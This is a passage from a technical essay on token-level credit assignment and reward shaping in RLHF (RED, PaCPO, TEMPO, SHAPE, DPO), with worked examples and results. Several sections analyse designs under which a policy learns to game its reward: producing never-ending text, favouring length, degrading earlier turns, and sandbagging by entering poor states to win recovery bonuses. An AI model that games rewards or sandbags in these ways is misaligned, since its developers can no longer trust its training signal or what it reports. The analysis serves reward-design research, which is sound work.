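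| | Sum of the two scores | RED's return |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 + 3.5 = 4.5 | (1 − 0) + (3.5 − 3) = 1.5 |
| Second answer | 1 + 2 = 3 | (1 − 0) + (2 − 0) = 3 |

RED reverses the order, so the model learns to leave the conversation in a poor state. A low opening score makes the next turn look like a large improvement. Adding the opening score back on the first token of each later turn prevents this. That score is known before the turn begins, so the correction needs no hindsight.

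If the developer instead treats the conversation so far as a fixed prompt and trains only the latest answer, the opening score is constant again. This is the case for datasets whose prompts contain earlier turns that someone else wrote.

A similar error can occur when the reward model scores only the finished conversation. User messages and tool outputs also change the prefix score. If the training code discards these changes because the model did not write the text, the differences no longer add up to the final score minus the opening score, and the missing amount may depend on what the model said before. The code can correct the total by crediting each change to the model's last token before the inserted text.

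### How good are prefix scores?

The guarantee holds even when the prefix scores are bad, so it gives no reason to expect the scores to help. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines prefix scores in a different setting, where a reward model guides the choice of each token during generation and the language model stays fixed. Its first theorem is that a reward model trained only on comparisons of finished responses may assign any value to a prefix, because the training loss contains no term for prefixes. In the paper's example, the reward model scores every prefix zero and every finished response correctly. If RED used such a model, the last token would receive the whole score, and RED would be identical to the sparse reward.

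The theorem concerns what the training data determine. In practice, a network uses the same weights to score prefixes and finished responses, so the two scores may still agree quite well. *InCo-DPO* (2025) compares them using instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each instruction, and the reward model ArmoRM scored both the first 100 tokens and the whole text of each response. The correlation was 0.81. Some responses had fewer than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical, which raises the correlation. It may also reflect differences between instructions, since some may receive high scores whatever the response. RED, however, needs prefix scores that distinguish between responses to the same prompt.

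*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) uses a different reward model and 50 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and reports that the correlation rises steadily as more of the response becomes available. Some rise is inevitable, because the prefix gradually becomes the full response. The scores are least informative for the early tokens, which have the most influence on what follows. In line with this, *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) finds that shorter prefixes produce smaller score gaps between preferred and rejected responses, and trains the reward model further on partial texts to make its scores consistent.

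The evidence on prefix scores is less favourable in mathematics. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) measures how well scores separate partial solutions that end correctly from those that end incorrectly. With a standard reward model, this separation fluctuated considerably as the solution grew. It was better and steadier with a model also trained so that its internal representations reflected where a solution was heading.

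Even a high correlation between prefix scores and final scores would not show that RED credits the right tokens, because RED uses the differences between the scores of neighbouring prefixes. Suppose the scores of two neighbouring prefixes have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error in their difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.7, while the true effect of a single token is often much smaller. These errors cancel when the token rewards are summed, but they can dominate the reward of an individual token.

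Scoring longer units of text may reduce the problem. According to *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024), ordinary reward models remain accurate on segments that are complete in meaning, where their scores approximate the expected final score. A developer could update the potential only at the end of each segment and hold it constant in between, as long as the prefix alone determines where segments end. The changes in potential would still sum to the final score minus the prompt's score, so the optimum would stay the same.

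The alternative is to train a scorer on prefixes. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses of a preference pair to the same length and give each prefix its response's label. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the difference between two prefix scores then determines the probability that a response starting with one prefix was preferred to a response starting with the other. This probability reflects the continuations in the preference data, which may differ from what the current policy would write. Process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, have a similar aim. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the text so far. This is close to the potential Ng and colleagues recommended, which is the expected return from the current state. Either scorer could replace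 u for unfinished texts without affecting the guarantee, provided the sparse reward still supplies the final score.

Li and colleagues asked twenty annotators to assess RED's token rewards. Each annotator saw ten responses with the reward of every token and judged whether the rewards reflected the importance of the main words. They found 97% of the reward sequences reasonable. The study included no rewards from another method and no deliberately wrong ones, so it is unclear how easily annotators would have rejected a poor division of the reward among tokens.

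### Experiments with PPO

The main experiments start from LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023. They use two datasets, Nectar, which contains answers that GPT-4 ranked, and TL;DR, which contains Reddit posts and summaries. The table gives the average reward-model score of responses to test prompts. RLOO is a simpler training algorithm than PPO and has no critic.

| Training | Nectar | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
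| PPO, sparse reward | 1.455 | 0.218 |
| PPO, RED | 3.475 | 0.222 |
| RLOO, sparse reward | −0.079 | 0.202 |
| RLOO, RED | 0.253 | 0.205 |

On Nectar, PPO with ABC scored −0.428, well below ordinary PPO, in contrast to the results of Chan and colleagues. RED's gain over the sparse reward was large on Nectar but tiny on TL;DR. In the 2024 version, the gain on TL;DR was substantial, from 1.88 to 2.84, but the later experiments used about six times as many posts for reinforcement learning, and the scores are on a visibly different scale.

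RED and the sparse reward have the same optimum, so the gap on Nectar reflects how far training had progressed within the available steps. With RED, the KL divergence, which measures the distance from the reference model, rose sharply early in training, and Li and colleagues report that higher rewards generally went with higher divergence. Some of RED's reward thus came from moving further from the reference model. A comparison at equal divergence would show whether RED also reaches a higher reward than training with the sparse reward.

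GPT-4's direct comparisons favour RED by smaller margins. On Nectar, GPT-4 preferred RED's answer in 33.0% of cases and ordinary PPO's in 19.5%, and called the rest ties. It preferred RED to ABC by 44.5% to 37.5%. RED's lead over ABC was thus smaller than its lead over ordinary PPO, although the reward model had placed ABC far below ordinary PPO. This suggests that the reward model exaggerates the differences between methods. On TL;DR, GPT-4 preferred RED to ordinary PPO by 51.5% to 43.5%. In a separate survey, twenty people chose the best of three responses and could select more than one. They selected RED's answer in 42.0% of cases on Nectar and ordinary PPO's in 23.5%, with 46.5% and 36.5% on TL;DR.

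Li and colleagues also tested RED with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. The baseline adjusts the weight of the harm score during training to keep the average harm below a threshold. With RED, the average harm score fell from 0.32 to −0.29 (negative values count as safe), while helpfulness barely changed, at 1.90 and 1.89. Subtracting an offset from the harm score cannot reorder responses, but it can change whether the average meets the threshold, so the weight adjustment has to use the original scores.

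Two further tests vary the token rewards but keep their sum fixed. In the 2024 version, giving each token an equal share of the score did worse than the sparse reward on Nectar, so spreading the score was not enough to produce the gain. In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues added noise to RED's token rewards without changing their total. (The base model is listed as LLaMA in the text but LLaMA 3 in the figure caption.) Such noise does not change any policy's expected return. If it averages to zero and does not depend on the text, it does not change the average reward-to-go either, so the test concerns how much random error training can tolerate. A wrong prefix score has a different effect, because it recurs whenever the model writes the same prefix and a critic can learn to expect it.

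### Why RLOO should not notice RED

The RLOO results are harder to explain. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought this algorithm to RLHF because they considered PPO needlessly complicated for it. RLOO stands for "REINFORCE leave-one-out". For each prompt, the model writes k responses. RLOO compares each response's return with the average return of the other k − 1 and multiplies the difference by the gradient of the whole response's log-probability:

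(Rᵢ − average of the other returns) · ∇log π(yᵢ|x).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the gradient stays unbiased because a response's baseline excludes that response's own return. The whole response counts as a single action, and individual tokens have no rewards. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that modelling partial responses is unnecessary when the reward is given only at the end.

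If RED supplies only the return of each response, it cannot affect this algorithm, because the prompt's score lowers every return by the same amount and cancels in the difference. With the four responses of the example tree as one sample, ba has a score of 3 and the other three average 5/3, so its advantage is 4/3. Under RED its return is 2 and the other three average 2/3, so its advantage is again 4/3. The same cancellation occurs for any redistribution that matches the score up to an offset.

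Li and colleagues nevertheless report different results for RLOO with and without RED. On Nectar, the test score rose from −0.079 to 0.253, but the score on training prompts fell from 1.264 to 0.298. If their implementation uses only whole returns, these differences must come from chance or other details of training.

Alternatively, the implementation may use the rewards from each token onward. Ahmadian and colleagues distinguish RLOO from this approach, which they call vanilla policy gradient and which normally subtracts a learned baseline for each prefix. Suppose it keeps RLOO's baseline, the average whole return of the other responses. With β_c = 1, the advantage of token t is then the ordinary RLOO advantage minus

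u(sₜ₋₁) − u(s₀).

This term depends only on the text before the token, so it does not change the average gradient. It acts as an additional baseline, which reduces noise if u predicts the final score well and can increase noise if u is misleading. In the sample of four, the final score of aa equals the average of the other three, so its second token has an ordinary advantage of 2 − 2 = 0. The prefix score of 4 changes this advantage to −3.

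Li and colleagues report much lower Nectar scores for RLOO than for PPO, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO outperformed PPO on all their datasets and models. Li and colleagues may not have tuned their RLOO runs well, in which case the gain from adding RED is weak evidence of RED's own effect.

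## Adding prefix scores to the final reward: where double counting arises

RED replaces the final reward with changes in the prefix score. The original form of shaping keeps the final reward and adds terms to it, and many developers do the same with prefix scores. Whether this counts the sequence score twice depends on how they treat the last token, where the prefix is the full sequence and its score is the sequence score.

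### Four placements on the example tree

In the four-response tree, the scorer gives 1 to the prompt, 4 to the unfinished text a and 1 to b. It gives each leaf its sequence score. The table shows the returns when the last token's reward is the sequence score and a developer adds prefix-score terms in four different ways.

| Terms added to the final reward | aa | ab | ba | bb | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
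| None (sparse reward) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | ba |
| Differences, with zero potential at the leaf | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | ba |
| Differences up to and including the final score | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | ba |
| Differences, omitting the last step | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | aa |
| Raw prefix score on every token before the last | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | aa |

With zero potential at the leaf, the prompt's score of 1 remains as an offset, as before.

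If the developer instead includes the differences between successive prefix scores all the way up to the final score, they sum to R(x,y) − u(s₀). Adding the final reward then double counts R(x,y), so the return is 2R(x,y) − u(s₀). The order of the responses stays the same, but the gaps between their returns double.

A developer might leave out the last difference because the last token already has its reward. The remaining differences then sum to u(sₙ₋₁) − u(s₀), and no later term subtracts the misleading score of 4. Every response keeps a bonus of 3 if it starts with a, so even ab, the worst response, gets a higher total reward than ba, the best. Grześ's warning about dropping the last shaping term applies here unchanged.

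Raw prefix scores go wrong for the same reason. The raw score on the last token is the sequence score, so it serves as the final reward. In two-token responses, raw prefix scores only add 1 to the returns in the row above, but in longer responses they accumulate. If every unfinished text scores 1, a 20-token response collects 19 points before its final reward and a 40-token response collects 39. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* for reward functions that language models write for simulated tasks, and point out that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or delay their end. With negative prefix scores, the model would learn to stop early instead, so whether it favours longer or shorter responses depends on where the scale's zero is set.

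### What changes when the score counts twice

Doubling the score is harmless if training maximises only the return. With a KL penalty, training maximises the expected value of 2R(x,y) minus β times the KL divergence. The same policy maximises the expected value of R(x,y) minus β/2 times the KL divergence, so double counting halves the effective KL penalty.

Suppose β is 1 and the reference model chooses each token in the example tree with probability ½. The optimal policy then writes ba with a probability of 53%, and its average score is 2.46. With double counting, the probability rises to 78% and the average score to 2.76, while the KL divergence from the reference model roughly triples, from 0.22 to 0.66. The whole difference comes from the weaker penalty, and halving β under the sparse reward would produce the same policy. A developer who compared the two schemes at the same β might mistakenly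 attribute the higher score to better credit assignment. The additive form of ABC has the same effect, since its return is 2R(x,y).

If the developer multiplies the differences by a weight w, the return is (1 + w)R(x,y) − w·u(s₀) and the effective penalty is β/(1 + w), so a small w does little harm.

Any other term in the objective loses relative weight in the same way. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.04 per token to keep responses short. A 20-token response that scores 3 then has a total reward of 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, and a 40-token response that scores 3.6 has 3.6 − 1.6 = 2.0. If the score counts twice, the totals become 5.2 and 5.6, so the longer response now has the higher reward. Double counting also weakens a penalty for harmful content, which matters more because the developer may have chosen its weight to rule out certain answers. In these cases the optimum changes even without a KL penalty.

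Some algorithms remove the factor of two as a side effect of normalisation. GRPO subtracts the average return of a group of responses to the same prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the offset and the factor both cancel if it receives only the whole return. A KL penalty applied outside the return then keeps its intended weight, but a length penalty inside the return is still weighted wrongly, because normalisation doesn't change the relative weights of the terms in the return.

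Setting the leaf potential to zero is simpler than compensating by doubling β and every other weight, and it leaves the existing settings valid.

### A second scorer adds a second objective

The prefix scores often come from a different model than the final reward, such as a process reward model that rates reasoning steps. Let v be its score. If the differences of v run up to the end of the response, with weight w, the return is

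R(x,y) + w·(v(sₙ) − v(s₀)).

v(sₙ) and R(x,y) are different quantities, so nothing is counted twice here, but the policy is now also rewarded for finishing with a high v. Suppose v is 3 at aa and 1 at the prompt and at the other three responses. With w = 1, the returns of aa, ab, ba and bb are 4, 1, 3 and 2, so aa is best. The optimum changes from ba to aa once w exceeds ½.

If the final reward checks only the answer to a mathematical problem, a developer may reasonably add a second score for sound reasoning. But the shaping theorem then no longer protects against errors in v, and the developer must choose w as carefully as any other objective. If v is only meant to speed up learning, its value at the leaf must be zero.

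*Length Value Model* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts values related to response length. Using its output as a potential with zero terminal value adds only an offset to the return, so it does not directly reward short outputs. Adding the same output as a bonus at the end would make it a length reward.

### Responses cut off at the length limit

A response that reaches the length limit has no end-of-text token, and the reward model may never have seen such a text in training. The developer can have the reward model score the fragment as it stands or assign a fixed low score. Assigning no score is equivalent to assigning 0. If finished responses typically score −2, a score of 0 favors responses that reach the limit over those that finish.

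Whatever score a response receives when it is cut off at the length limit, the potential there must be zero. Code that resets the potential only at the end-of-text token doesn't ensure this. Suppose an unfinished response reaches the limit with a prefix score of 4, the prompt's score is 1, and the developer has assigned the response a score of 0. With the potential reset to zero, its return is 0 − 1 = −1. Without the reset, its return is 0 + 4 − 1 = 3, which is higher than the return of 2 that ba earns for a score of 3, so the model learns to write promising text that never ends.

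A scheme like RED, which uses only differences between prefix scores, has a related problem with cut-off responses. The last difference includes the fragment's prefix score, so the fragment scores 4 by default. To penalise cut-off responses, the developer must replace that prefix score with the chosen score.

*HarnessMDP* (2026), on training a controller for the software around a language model, avoids double counting by indexing the potential by step and defining it as zero at the final step H. The shaping terms therefore add only an offset to the return. The paper's experiments set the potential to zero at every step, so they do not show whether a nonzero potential would have helped.

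### Credit from paired conversations

In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the zero-potential rule to whole conversations. In each scenario, two agents with private information talk until they agree on a plan, and then each writes it down separately. Every scenario has two versions, which the paper calls worlds, that differ in one private fact, and no plan is correct in both. For example, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. In one world she can attend and wants him to review a slide, while in the other she cannot attend and he has to present.

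The final reward is

R = 0.8F + 0.2I.

F is 1 if a program finds that the two records match and satisfy both agents' private conditions. I is 1 if a language-model judge finds that the conversation supports the recorded plan. The agent receives this reward only at the last turn, when it submits its record.

Their method, Paired-Credit Policy Optimization (PaCPO), spreads the reward over the turns as follows:

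1. After each turn, it asks the agent, outside the conversation, which plan it would record if the conversation ended there.
2. It checks this tentative plan in both worlds, together with the tentative plan from the same turn of the other world's conversation.
3. It sets the potential to 0.25 if the plan fits its own world.
4. It adds 0.10 if the plan fits and the other world's plan would not, and subtracts 0.10 in the reverse case. This step applies only once the fact that separates the worlds is available in both conversations.
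5. It sets the potential to zero before the first turn and at the last turn, and adds each turn's change in potential to that turn's reward.

Before Maya answers, Leo's tentative plan is the same in both worlds, so it may fit one of them by luck. After she answers, a good agent makes a different plan in each world, and each plan fits only the world it was made for.

Kang and colleagues give a three-turn example with a final reward of 1 and potentials of 0, 0.25, 0.35 and 0. Shaping changes the turn rewards from 0, 0 and 1 to 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65, so the last turn receives the final reward minus the credit PaCPO has already given. If the final record failed both checks, the last turn would receive −0.35 and the total would be 0. Without the final potential of zero, the agent would keep 0.35 for a plan it had abandoned.

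The total is exact regardless of the quality of the tentative plans. The potential is not strictly a function of the prefix, because it also depends on a randomly sampled plan and a second conversation. Neither depends on what the agent later says in its own conversation, so they add noise to the reward-to-go without biasing it. The language model that marks when the decisive fact came out could introduce hindsight, because it reads the recorded dialogue and a later remark might influence which earlier turn it marks.

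PaCPO's potential also changes during training, because the current policy supplies the tentative plans. Müller and Kudenko rely on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that such changes preserve the guarantee. *Length Value Model* warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy change together. The two positions concern different things. In PaCPO the changes in potential still cancel within each conversation, so the totals remain correct. But the reward for the same turn may differ from one batch to the next, and a critic trained on the old rewards then has to be updated to fit the new ones.

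Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 384 conversations per method and tested it on 240 tasks. The main measure is the share of tasks that pass both checks.

| Training | Tasks passing both checks |
|---|---|
| None | 20.42% |
| PPO, final reward only | 25.00% |
| GRPO, final reward only | 26.25% |
| PaCPO | 28.33% |
| PaCPO, second plan from the same world | 26.25% |
| PaCPO, credit moved to random turns | 26.25% |
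| PaCPO, credit before the fact is known | 25.83% |

The last three rows test the design and suggest that the comparison between worlds, the timing of the credit and the wait for the decisive fact all matter. However, PaCPO's lead over these versions is only five or six tasks out of 240, and its lead over PPO is eight. The standard error of a single rate in this range is almost 3 percentage points, and each result comes from one training run. PaCPO and GRPO both passed the program's check 52.92% of the time, so PaCPO's advantage over GRPO came from the judge's check, which the potential does not measure. The methods used the same number of conversations, but PaCPO also needed computation to generate the tentative plans.

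Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, use almost the same construction for agents that act, read the result and act again. They also keep the outcome reward and set the potential to zero at the end, but not at the start, so the total has a harmless offset. Their version allows discounting, provided the shaping terms and the return use the same discount. They also state that a step-by-step reward is safe only if, after every history, the actions that maximise the remaining step rewards are among those that maximise the final outcome.

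### Bonuses that count only at their own step

The schemes so far add rewards, so a token's reward-to-go includes the terms of later tokens. The gain from a misleading prefix and the later loss both count towards the token that caused them, which is why they cancel. Several methods for mathematical reasoning instead add the change in potential directly to the advantage of the step where it occurs, so the later loss affects only the later step.

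In the example tree, suppose each token receives the sequence score plus α times its own change in u, and the policy chooses the second token at random. As the first token, a receives 1.5 + 3α on average and b receives 2.5. Training therefore favours a once α exceeds ⅓, although no best response starts with a. Setting the leaf potential to zero does not help, because the first token's signal contains no leaf term. Nor does subtracting u(sₜ₋₁), which acts only as a baseline, so on average the bonus amounts to α times the raw score of the next prefix.

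The experiments of Wu, Wang and Yao show the effect directly. Their agent chooses among tools that return noisy evidence about a hidden target, then names the target. The task is small enough to compute the optimal policy exactly. Each tool call earns credit for its immediate progress and for later progress, which is weighted by a discount that they vary between 0 and 1. Only the call's own progress counts when the discount is 0, while at 1 the call's expected total credit equals the expected outcome, up to a baseline that the action cannot affect.

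At low discounts, the trained models behaved like a rule that looks only one step ahead. Between discounts of 0.5 and 0.7, they began to agree more often with the optimal policy. Between 0.90 and 0.95, the last conflicts between the reward and the optimal actions disappeared from the test set. The progress measure was the same throughout, so the change in behaviour came from how far its effects reached. A fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter language model showed the same contrast between outcome rewards and one-step rewards. These tasks are small and use hand-written progress measures, and they do not show how large the effect is in ordinary reasoning.

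### Progress rewards and the policy's own value

Own-step bonuses became prominent with Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*. They measure the progress of a reasoning step by a second policy, the prover. The bonus is the change in the probability that the prover completes the solution correctly. In their training formula, the signal for a step a after the prefix s is

Q^π(s,a) + α·A^μ(s,a),

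where π is the policy in training and μ is the prover. Q^π is the policy's expected outcome after the step, and A^μ is the prover's change in success probability. Setlur and colleagues cite potential functions as their inspiration, but their objective draws the prefixes from the previous version of the policy and treats them as fixed. A step therefore gets no credit for bonuses that it makes possible later.

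If the bonuses were included in later sums, they would add up to the outcome minus the prover's chance of success at the start. The return would be (1 + α)R(x,y) minus an offset, which is double counting again, and the prover's estimates for the intermediate steps would cancel. The prover can influence the average update only because each bonus is applied only at its own step.

That influence can help exploration, but it can also favour worse steps. Suppose the policy succeeds 50% of the time from step A and 70% from step B, while the prover succeeds 60% of the time from A and 20% from B. The signals are 0.5 + 0.6α for A and 0.7 + 0.2α for B, so training favours A, the worse step for the policy, once α exceeds ½. Setlur and colleagues therefore look for provers whose advantages correlate with the policy's own but still distinguish its steps. A very strong prover barely distinguishes them,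 because it can succeed from almost any step. They report an accuracy gain of more than 6% over outcome rewards and five to six times better sample efficiency.

They also consider using the policy as its own prover and conclude that the update would be exactly the same as with outcome rewards alone. Its direction would be the same, but it would be 1 + α times as large, because the signal is the policy's own advantage plus α times that advantage. With a KL penalty, this factor would matter in the same way as double counting in the return.

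Tran, Yao and Yu (2026), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, come close to this case. Their method, TEMPO, samples several responses to a prompt and arranges them in a prefix tree. The value V(s) of a prefix is the average outcome of the sampled responses that share it. According to the method's 2025 preprint, *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, the advantage of a token is

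( R − average R + V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) ) / standard deviation of R,

with the average and the standard deviation taken over the group. Only the token's own change in V appears, so the bonus does not enter the sums of earlier tokens.

If the sample contains each response of the example tree once, V is 2 at the prompt, 1.5 at a and 2.5 at b. Before the division, the advantages are:

| Response | Outcome part | First token | Second token |
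|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| ab | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| ba | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| bb | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

GRPO would give every token of aa and bb an advantage of zero, but TEMPO discourages the first a and encourages the first b. Averaged over the responses, the first token's advantage under TEMPO is −1 for a and +1 for b, compared with −0.5 and +0.5 under GRPO. The bonus therefore doubles the average advantage without changing its sign.

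This works because V estimates the policy's own chance of success, unlike the misleading u or a different prover. At a prefix that k sampled responses share, the bonus adds on average 1 − 1/k times the push from the raw outcome, before the division by the standard deviation. The 1/k is subtracted because each response's own outcome is part of V(sₜ₋₁). The bonus is therefore zero where a response shares its prefix with no other. Responses share a prefix only while they are identical token by token, so in long texts most nonzero bonuses fall near the beginning. Tran and colleagues also train without a KL penalty, so there is no penalty for the larger push to weaken.

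With Qwen3-4B, TEMPO scored 91.0% on the MATH benchmark to GRPO's 87.6%, and 79.2% to 76.1% on medical exam questions. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, TEMPO scored 87.0% to GRPO's 82.4% on MATH, and 59.2% to 56.2% on the medical questions. Since the average direction at each choice is the same, the gain must come from less noise or from the greater weight on early choices. Training GRPO with that extra weight alone would help tell the two apart.

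### Potentials that measure something else

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) is based on potential-based shaping, but it too adds the shaping term to the advantage of a single segment of reasoning. Its potential is the share of correct answers when the model has to stop reasoning and answer within about 16 tokens. This can differ from the chance of success if the model continues to reason.

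Suppose the potential is 0.5. One segment lowers it to 0.3 but always leads to a correct answer. Another raises it to 0.7 and leads to a correct answer 90% of the time. With the paper's weight of 0.3 on the change in potential, and no discounting, the first segment gets 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 on average and the second gets 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.96. Training would favour the less reliable segment, because the recovery from 0.3 is credited to later segments.

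Ai and colleagues also lower the discount factor for longer segments, from 1 to as little as 0.9, to penalize verbosity. They acknowledge that this changes the original objective. Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points over GRPO and responses became about 30% shorter. These results support the method as a new objective that favors brevity, so a proof that it leaves the optima unchanged would be irrelevant.

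The same distinction between own-step bonuses and sums determines whether Ai and colleagues' criticism of an earlier method, MRT, is correct. As they describe it, MRT gives a segment the advantage R + α(R − Φ(s)), where s is the prefix at its start. They argue that the model can benefit from sandbagging, which means deliberately entering poor states to get a larger bonus for recovering. But the formula applies only to the segment that starts at s. Φ(s) is already fixed by then, so it acts as a baseline and gives the earlier segment no reason to make Φ(s) low. The incentive would exist if a developer used the bonuses as rewards and summed them, because every potential would enter the total with a minus sign. Ai and colleagues state that the intermediate potentials cancel in this sum, but they do not cancel under the formula given.

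An own-step bonus can preserve the best choice without being a potential difference. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) trains models to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks formal mathematics. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics. Every tactic scores 1 if the whole proof passes. Otherwise, tactics before the first error score d₁ and those from the first error onward score d₂. Kim and Yun add this score, minus the group's average outcome, to the advantage of each tactic's first token. They found training unstable when they summed the rewards into returns, so they don't compute returns. They describe the scheme as an approximation of potential-based shaping, with the probability of completing the proof as the potential.

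After an error-free start, a valid tactic that leads to a complete proof with probability p scores d₁ + (1 − d₁)p on average, and a faulty tactic scores d₂. As long as d₂ is no larger than d₁ and d₁ is below 1, the tactic most likely to lead to a complete proof therefore has the highest average score. This may not hold for individual tokens, because the bonus goes only to the first token. A token that usually begins valid but useless tactics can earn more than one that begins riskier tactics with a better chance of finishing the proof. With 64 attempts per problem, the method raised STP-Lean's success rate from 56.7% to 59.2% on the MiniF2F benchmark but left it almost unchanged on ProofNet, at 19.0% compared with 19.1%.

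## Token rewards from policy log-ratios: DPO and RTO

The methods so far take their token rewards from a scorer, such as a reward model or an estimate of the chance of success. A model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model, itself yields a number for every token. This number is β times the log-ratio, which compares the token's probability under the trained policy π with its probability under the reference model:

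r̂ₜ = β log [ π(yₜ|sₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ|sₜ₋₁) ].

It is positive if preference training has made the token more probable and negative if training has made it less probable.

### Why the log-ratios add up to the score

As the discussion of RED's offset noted, the optimal policy under a KL penalty has a known form. With its normalising factor written out, it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

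where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) over all responses y. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

β log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = R(x,y) − β log Z(x).

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the left side is the sum of the token rewards r̂ₜ. Their return is the sequence score minus β log Z(x), which is an offset because it depends only on the prompt.

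In the four-response tree, let β be 1 and let the reference model choose each token with probability ½. Then Z(x) is (e² + e¹ + e³ + e²)/4, or about 9.40, and its logarithm is 2.24. The optimal policy chooses a as the first token with probability 0.27 and as the second token with probability 0.73, whichever token came first. The log-ratio for a is log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62 at the first position and log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 at the second.

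| Response | First token | Second token | Return | Sequence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | −0.62 | 0.38 | −0.24 | 2 |
| ab | −0.62 | −0.62 | −1.24 | 1 |
| ba | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 3 |
| bb | 0.38 | −0.62 | −0.24 | 2 |

Every return is 2.24 below the score.

DPO uses the same equation in reverse. For each response, it computes the left side with the policy in training, uses the result as the response's score in the Bradley–Terry model, and adjusts the policy to fit the annotators' choices. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels and DPO doesn't have to sum over all possible responses.

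The reward r̂ₜ depends only on the prefix and the token, so it involves no hindsight and must have a potential on the prefix tree. At the optimum, this potential is V*(s), the highest expected score that any policy can still reach from s after paying the remaining KL penalty. For an unfinished prefix, V*(s) equals β times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's completions. At a leaf it is zero. The log-ratio reward is then

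r̂ₜ = sparse reward + V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋₁).

In the example, V* is 2.24 at the prompt, 1.62 at a and 2.62 at b. If the first token is a, it gets a reward of 1.62 − 2.24 = −0.62, and if the second token is also a, it gets 2 − 1.62 = 0.38. V*(a) lies between 1.5, the average score of the reference model's completions of a, and 2, their best score. It moves from the best score towards the average as β increases.

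Ng and colleagues suggested the optimal value of each state as a good potential, and V* is that value under a KL penalty. With log-ratio rewards, a token's own reward determines its optimal probability, π_ref(yₜ|sₜ₋₁) · exp(r̂ₜ/β), which follows directly from how those rewards are defined. Li and colleagues applied this formula to RED, where it fails because the optimal probability also depends on later rewards. However, computing the exact log-ratio rewards requires the optimal policy, which is what training is meant to find.

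### The equivalence class of token rewards

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) is the source of the equivalence that Li and colleagues used for RED's offset, between sequence rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues extend it to tokens in *From r to Q*. They call two token rewards r and r′ equivalent if some potential Φ satisfies

r′(sₜ₋₁,yₜ) = r(sₜ₋₁,yₜ) + Φ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁).

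On the prefix tree, this definition makes all non-hindsight token rewards equivalent unless it also constrains Φ at the leaves. The paper's Theorem 1 assumes that V* is zero at terminal states. If the definition requires the same of Φ, or at least requires Φ to have one common value at all leaves of a prompt, each class consists of the non-hindsight token rewards whose returns differ only by an offset that is constant for each prompt.

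The log-ratio selects one member of this class. After any unfinished prefix, the optimal policy's next-token probabilities sum to 1, so its rewards satisfy

sum of π_ref(y|s) · exp(r̂(s,y)/β) over all next tokens y = 1.

The original DPO paper has one such equation per prompt, and the token version has one per unfinished prefix. The example tree has three unfinished prefixes and three unknown potential values, Φ(s₀), Φ(a) and Φ(b), so the equations determine all three. Rafailov and colleagues call the reward function selected this way the optimal advantage function, because it equals the value of choosing a token minus the optimal value of the prefix before it.

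They also prove that token rewards and optimal Q-functions on the prefix tree correspond one to one. The proof works backwards from the leaves and relies on generation never returning to an earlier prefix. They conclude that a language model is always optimal for some token reward. This is as weak a condition as the potential form, because every policy is optimal for the reward given by its own log-ratios. The link between the reward and what people want therefore has to come from preference data.

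### What comparisons of complete responses cannot decide

The sparse reward, RED's differences and the log-ratios belong to the same class on the example tree. They give ba returns of 3, 2 and 0.76, and aa returns of 2, 1 and −0.24. Under each reward, the return of ba is 1 higher than that of aa, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that annotators prefer ba to aa in 73% of comparisons.

Even if the annotators judged token by token, giving *a* 3 points as the first token and subtracting them later, as RED does on this tree, DPO trained on their comparisons would still give that first *a* a reward of −0.62. DPO arrives at a definite number only because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1 after each prefix. The number also depends on the reference model. If the reference model followed *a* with another *a* 90% of the time instead of 50%, V*(a) would rise to 1.93, and *b*'s lead over *a* as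 the first token would shrink from 1 to 0.69, even though the annotators' preferences would be the same.

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) makes a stronger claim about the log-ratios. It assumes that a response's reward is a linear combination of token rewards and states that DPO gives an optimal estimate of such a decomposition. It then uses the estimate to select key tokens for further training. But a sequence score has infinitely many decompositions, and DPO's loss contains only the totals, so it cannot single out one of them. The selected tokens may still be useful, but experiments would have to test that.

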